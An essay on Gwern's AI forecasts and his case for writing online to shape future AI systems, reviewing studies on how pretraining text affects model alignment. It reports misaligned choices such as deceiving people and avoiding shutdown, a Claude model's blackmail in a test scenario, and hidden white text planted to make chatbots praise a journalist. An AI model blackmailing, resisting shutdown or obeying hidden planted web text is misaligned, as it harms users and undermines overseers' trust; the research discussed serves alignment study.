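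In his notes, he grades only some of his predictions. He later confirmed an aside about Japanese carmakers and hydrogen, but he hasn't graded his prediction of "no major progress in self-driving cars" or his guess that China was probably overrated.

Gwern mentions AGI dates only in passing. He worried that China might invade Taiwan and wreck its chip factories, and wrote that if that happened, everyone could forget about "all those 2029 AGI forecasts". He doesn't say whose forecasts they were or whether he agreed with them. A forecast that started at 2052 and moved two years earlier each year would have reached 2032 by then, so the remark is compatible with what he told Patel but doesn't confirm it.

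### Should he have believed it earlier?

If Gwern had believed Moravec in 2005, he would have been right, but it isn't obvious that he would have been reasonable. Many people had confident theories about how AI would arrive, and most were wrong. We remember Moravec and Legg because they were right, but a reader in 2005 couldn't have known that they would be. Anyone who adopted all of Moravec's views would also have adopted his mistakes. Gwern has since written that Moravec overestimated progress in robotics and underestimated the importance of training.

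In an invented example, a reader in 2005 gives the compute-first view a 5% chance, and each later success of deep learning is three times as likely if the view is right as if it is wrong. One success raises the 5% to 14%, and three more raise it to 32%, 59% and 81%. The reader updates correctly each time, but in hindsight can look as if they resisted an obvious conclusion for years.

However, the result depends heavily on the starting point. A reader who begins at 0.1% reaches only about 7.5% after the same four successes, and "ludicrous" sounds more like 0.1% than 5%. Gwern was sensible to doubt the argument in the mid-2000s, but if he was at fault then, I think it was for being far too sure that the argument was silly.

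Gwern's best defence is in his 2019 draft. He describes an "epistemic trap" in which the most general methods do worst while computers are small, because researchers get better results by building in what they already know. Those specialised methods then attract the research effort. The general method has no good results yet, so people ignore anyone who forecasts that it will win once hardware improves. Researchers escape the trap only when computing becomes so cheap that someone can work through all the failures with almost no funding. Until then, the believers have no convincing argument, and it is reasonable for sceptics to ask for results.

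This defence only works until about 2012, when a single GPU could already produce record-breaking results. In the interview Gwern lists later evidence that most people missed. While developing its game-playing system AlphaZero, DeepMind trained many versions and noticed that the better ones needed less searching through possible moves. BigGAN, an image generator, handled 300 million images when people were insisting that its type of network couldn't get past a few million. Above all, a 2017 paper on scaling laws from the Chinese company Baidu showed improvement continuing practically without limit. He says it should have been the most important paper of the year, but it had no immediate use and people forgot it.

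Branwen presents these as things other people overlooked, and doesn't say when he noticed them himself. In the 2019 draft, he asks which graph he should have believed and says he can't remember any performance graphs for neural networks. He may have meant graphs from the 1990s or earlier, since his question goes back that far. If he also meant recent ones, he too had overlooked the Baidu paper two years after it appeared.

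That paper couldn't show which abilities a lower error would bring, whereas GPT-3 could, so even a careful reader of the paper should have changed their mind only moderately. Researchers at DeepMind and Google Brain had at least as much evidence as Gwern, and by his account in 2020 they still didn't believe in scaling the way OpenAI did. When GPT-3 appeared, many researchers called it a disappointment. Gwern was therefore late compared with Moravec and Legg but early compared with most AI researchers, and there is much evidence that he was too slow only for the years 2017 to 2019.

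Gwern doesn't claim to know what he should have done instead. At the end of the interview, Patel asked which open questions Gwern hoped to see answered by 2050, and one of his answers was "How should we have predicted the deep learning revolution?"

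## Why did Gwern urge people to write for future AI systems?

Gwern argued that text published now can teach future AI systems what its author knows, push them towards its author's values and let them model the author as a person. He made the case on LessWrong in August 2024, the month of the interview, and also posted it on his own site. He thought people were retreating from public writing, partly because LLMs can work out who wrote an anonymous text, an ability he calls "truesight". He replied in *You Should Write More Online* that hiding is worse, because people who stop writing erase their knowledge, preferences and goals from the models. He thinks short-sighted people give up too soon because the dangers are immediate and the benefits come later.

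Gwern tells writers to ask themselves two questions. The first is "is this useful for an LLM to learn?" A reader of his original comment pointed out that every search-engine spammer would say yes to this, so it is too easy to pass. The second is whether they would still do the work now if they knew for sure that an LLM could do it in four years. Four years from August 2024 is August 2028, which fits the planning date he gave Patel. The question is useful even if that date is wrong, because people have to imagine being given the finished product and then notice whether anything else about the work matters to them.

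Patel quoted the post's line that "there has never been a more vital hinge-y time to write", and asked whether Gwern hoped to steer the models or to preserve himself in them. Gwern said he meant both. He said that people who write are voting on the future of the "Shoggoth", a nickname for AI taken from a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. The votes are tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model learns to predict. Gwern thinks that hardly anyone outside the leading labs has any other influence, and that values nobody has written down don't exist for the AI. Writers are also deciding how future models will see and treat them, which he calls a sort of immortality.

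### Three tests for a project

In the interview, Branwen says he takes on a project if he would enjoy it regardless of what AI can do, if he is doing only the human part and leaving the rest to a later AI, or if he is recording something not yet written down that would help "future AI versions of me". He tries to avoid all other projects.

Suppose a woman wants to make a family cookbook. An AI can type up 80 recipes from photographs, convert the measurements and design the pages, so she should do those jobs only if she likes them. Choosing the recipes and describing the book she wants are her job. No one has written down her grandmother's explanation of how the dough should feel, or of which dishes everyone only pretended to like. That explanation passes the last test, and it is the only part that can't wait. The cookbook as a whole neither passes nor fails, but by these tests she should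 start by visiting her grandmother and taking notes.

Gwern's slogan for what a machine can't replace is "the AI cannot eat ice cream for you". If an AI chose your favourite flavour, the choice would be worthless because it wouldn't be your preference. An AI can still predict your preference, though, and could do so easily if you had praised pistachio in forty posts.

Gwern makes a similar distinction when Patel asks what superhuman historians won't be able to learn about the present. He expects them to recover from almost anyone's writing any stable characteristic that the person would keep after amnesia. He thinks they will lose whatever people ordinarily forget, such as events in their lives, how they felt at a particular time or what they thought of a film. By that reasoning, a diarist short of time would do better to write about last night's film before their general taste in films.

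### Teaching models facts and arguments

In *Writing For The AIs*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander separates three aims that Gwern mostly treats together: telling AIs what you know, persuading them, and helping them to model you. The evidence is best for the first aim. A model that learns to predict a page picks up some of its content, and a chatbot with web search can also look the page up.

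Gwern uploads his code to the code-sharing site GitHub with long explanations and examples so that LLMs get better at helping him. This doesn't always work, because the labs may collect a different version of what he publishes. In a later comment, he says that LLMs keep flagging his Wikipedia links as errors, apparently because they have trained on his finished web pages and hardly ever on the source files, where those links look different.

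GPT has answered Alexander's questions by referring him to his own old posts, and he is glad if it refers other people to them too. But he thinks this will last only a few years, until AIs can review the evidence equally well themselves. He is surely right about summaries of published research, and Gwern's four-year question leads to the same conclusion. The grandmother's dough is different, because an AI can't review evidence that nobody recorded.

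The economist Tyler Cowen also writes for AI, but with a more worldly aim. His blog, Marginal Revolution, reposted Gwern's comment as *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you write?* (2024), and he later wrote a Bloomberg column about writing for AI. In *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, an essay for The American Scholar, Kagan-Kans (2025) reports that Cowen hopes to gain more influence, teach AIs about things he cares about, and have a chance of "intellectual immortality". Cowen advises leaving out background that AIs already know, being nice to them, and telling them what upsets you and what you treasure. Kagan-Kans notes that Cowen ultimately wants to reach other people through the chatbots they consult. That can work with today's systems, without a superintelligence.

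### Shifting what models value

Alexander is more doubtful that an essay can change what AIs believe or value. He expects companies to override the training text on sensitive subjects such as religion. If they don't, he thinks his essay arguing for atheism will have little effect among so much other writing on the subject, and an AI clever enough to think the question through won't need it.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested how much training text about AI affects a model's behaviour. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only what the text said about AI. They then gave the models short scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. Claude wrote the scenarios from material on AI safety, including *AI 2027* and interviews from Patel's podcast.

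| Training text | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Web text plus about 1% on misaligned AIs | 51% |
| Web text plus about 1% on well-behaved AIs | 9% |

The text about well-behaved AIs also reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on scenarios for which the researchers had generated no matching documents. After both models went through the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on this text made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without it.

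One author is tiny by comparison. The added text came to 5.5 billion tokens, and a writer who publishes a million words produces about 1.3 million, so it would take more than 4,000 such writers to match it. But the researchers spread their documents over 2,671 scenarios, which works out at

5.5 billion ÷ 2,671 ≈ 2.1 million tokens each.

A prolific writer who stuck to one narrow question could get close to that. Nobody has shown that this amount would work alone, and commercial models train on far more text. Still, this is the best reply to the objection that one person's writing is a drop in the ocean, because little has been written about some questions. An essay on a neglected question may be much of what a model ever trains on about it, while an essay for atheism joins millennia of others.

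Alexander mentions Aaron Silverbook's brute-force alternative of publishing 5,000 related novels. Tice and colleagues tried stories from Silverbook's group, Hyperstition. In the LessWrong discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one of the researchers says the stories did less well than the main documents, probably because the documents were denser with information.

The evidence on post-training is less favorable to Gwern's argument. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a March 2026 experiment with about 340 million tokens of the same documents and a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI trained the model on the documents between pretraining and post-training, a stage called midtraining, and then used RL to train it to reason. On the original scenarios, documents about good AIs still led to better choices than documents about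 bad ones, though the difference was smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two kinds had similar effects on most tests, and both sometimes led to better results than using no documents. When the models acted as agents, the documents made no significant difference on average. The voting metaphor fits these results poorly, since documents about good and bad AIs often had similar effects.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how much later training it takes to override earlier text. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about choosing crews for trading voyages according to a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter was always also the most profitable choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the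 researchers changed 164 of the examples to favour profit, that figure fell to 13%, but in conversation the model still recalled the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

So Alexander is largely right wherever a company trains for a particular answer. But no company can train for every answer, and earlier text can affect how a model handles the rest. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they first train on documents about different intended values. Baines and colleagues found a weaker version of this effect. For two charter rules that the fine-tuning left out, the documents raised one model's compliance from 19% to 53%. Companies will certainly take a position on religion, but they have less reason to take one on most of the things an essayist cares about.

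Ordinary writers may already have influenced models, or "voted" in Gwern's terms, without meaning to. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes an earlier Claude model's blackmail in a test scenario mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced such behaviour by more than a factor of three using documents about Claude's constitution and stories about a well-behaved AI.

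Gwern also thinks it could matter to be in the earliest training data. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They added short first-person moral reflections to about 10% of the documents in a 3-billion-parameter model's training text. Adding the reflections from the start improved the model's choices on unfamiliar moral dilemmas by 19 percentage points more than adding them only at the end. The benefit shrank when post-training didn't match. Tice and colleagues had found that text added late worked nearly as well as text spread throughout training, so the best timing is still unclear. Whatever the best timing, an outside writer can't add text to 10% of a model's training documents.

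Gwern hopes that, in the longer term, a writer's influence will compound as models learn from text that earlier models wrote. Kagan-Kans points out that it may instead fade as AIs rely more on their own reasoning. These experiments don't settle the question, because none tracked an author's influence from one generation of models to the next.

The objection about a much smarter AI applies less to preferences than to arguments, because a superintelligence could find better arguments but couldn't deduce someone's preferences from intelligence alone. Alexander accepts that a superintelligence might find no objective basis for his tastes, but wonders why they should constrain people in the year 3000. The ice cream remark suggests that a writer can record a preference for an AI to use when dealing with that writer, without asking the AI to apply it to anyone else.

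### Letting models recognise the writer

Identifying who wrote a passage helps a model predict the next word, so training on an author's work can teach it to identify and imitate that author. Gwern says LLMs can identify and imitate him. He also reports that current LLMs "apparently" contain a "Gwern" mentor persona, which often appears when a conversation turns to the model itself. Janus, a pseudonymous writer on LLMs, traces this persona to Gwern's early essays on GPT-3. When Gwern wrote them, he was one of the few people asking what it is like to be an LLM and how processing text in chunks instead of letters affects it.

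This is Gwern's best example of a single author's influence, and it is plausible because he had so little competition. But he doesn't say how often the persona appears, and only training a model without his essays could show that they caused it.

Gwern's warning example is Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter who published a disturbing conversation with Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Gwern told Patel that all current LLMs mistreat Roose because the affair "revealed" him to be a liar who invades privacy. In an extract from his article in Longreads, Roose says that readers sent him screenshots of chatbots that seemed hostile to him. When a user asked Meta's Llama 3 how it felt about Roose, it produced a rant that ended "I hate Kevin Roose." This evidence is too thin to support Gwern's claim about all LLMs, because people tend to share the most striking screenshots and the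 user's question invited Llama 3 to express a feeling.

Bjarnason, a sceptical web developer, thinks the model was only repeating a common online reaction to Roose. That explanation fits Gwern's mechanism but weakens Gwern's advice to write as the person you would like to become. Many outlets had covered the Sydney story, so models probably learned about Roose mostly from what other people wrote, which he couldn't control.

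To repair his reputation, Roose then put flattering text on his website in invisible white letters, according to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*. Within days chatbots were praising him, though he couldn't rule out coincidence. ChatGPT also picked up a planted claim that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon, which it labelled as humorous. A few days is too short to train a new model, so the chatbots must have found the text by searching the web. Text found this way can influence chatbots quickly, but its effect can disappear as soon as someone edits the page.

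Alexander also finds the idea of being modelled creepy. He hates AI imitations of his style, doubts that a simulation would really be him, and doesn't want to end up as an ape in a "transhuman zoo". Kagan-Kans offers a version of Pascal's wager. If digital resurrection never happens, the writer has wasted some time, and if it does, they gain an almost endless life. The wager assumes that resurrection would be good, which Alexander questions. Kagan-Kans admits that anyone who dreads it should never write at all.

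A better reply is that it is too late for an established writer to refuse. If Gwern is right about stable traits, Alexander's old posts already reveal most of his, and stopping writing would only make the copy less accurate. That doesn't make the copy welcome, and Gwern seems to see the drawback too, since he ends his post with a passage in which Borges complains that the public "Borges" is taking over his life and distorting it.

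### Writing for today's models

In *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025), Gwern describes work on getting current LLMs to write well and adapt to a particular person. He proposes having an LLM interview someone with the questions that would reveal most about their psychology. He also suspects that a mathematician's taste can be described with relatively few parameters. If the same is true of other tastes, that would support the possibility Alexander raised, that a short list of moral opinions would do as well as a whole writing career.

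Gwern has also written a *Manual of Style* that explains his site's conventions to both people and LLMs. He wants the finished guide to teach even an LLM that has never seen a gwern.net essay how to write one, whether it gets the guide from a prompt, a web search or its training. This is nearly the opposite of Cowen's advice to leave out the background. One of the guide's techniques is the "anti-example", in which Gwern asks an LLM to improve a passage, which turns it into chatbot prose. He then presents the chatbot's version as the text to correct and the original as the correction.

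There is no good evidence yet that the guide works. Gwern called it a draft, said he hadn't used it directly for any writing, and had no idea whether it would help a current LLM that read it in a prompt. But he also cited research showing that models can memorise a fact and still fail to recall it, and that adding paraphrases or questions and answers to the training text helps, even though these contain nothing new. A model may therefore have trouble recalling a preference that a writer states only once.
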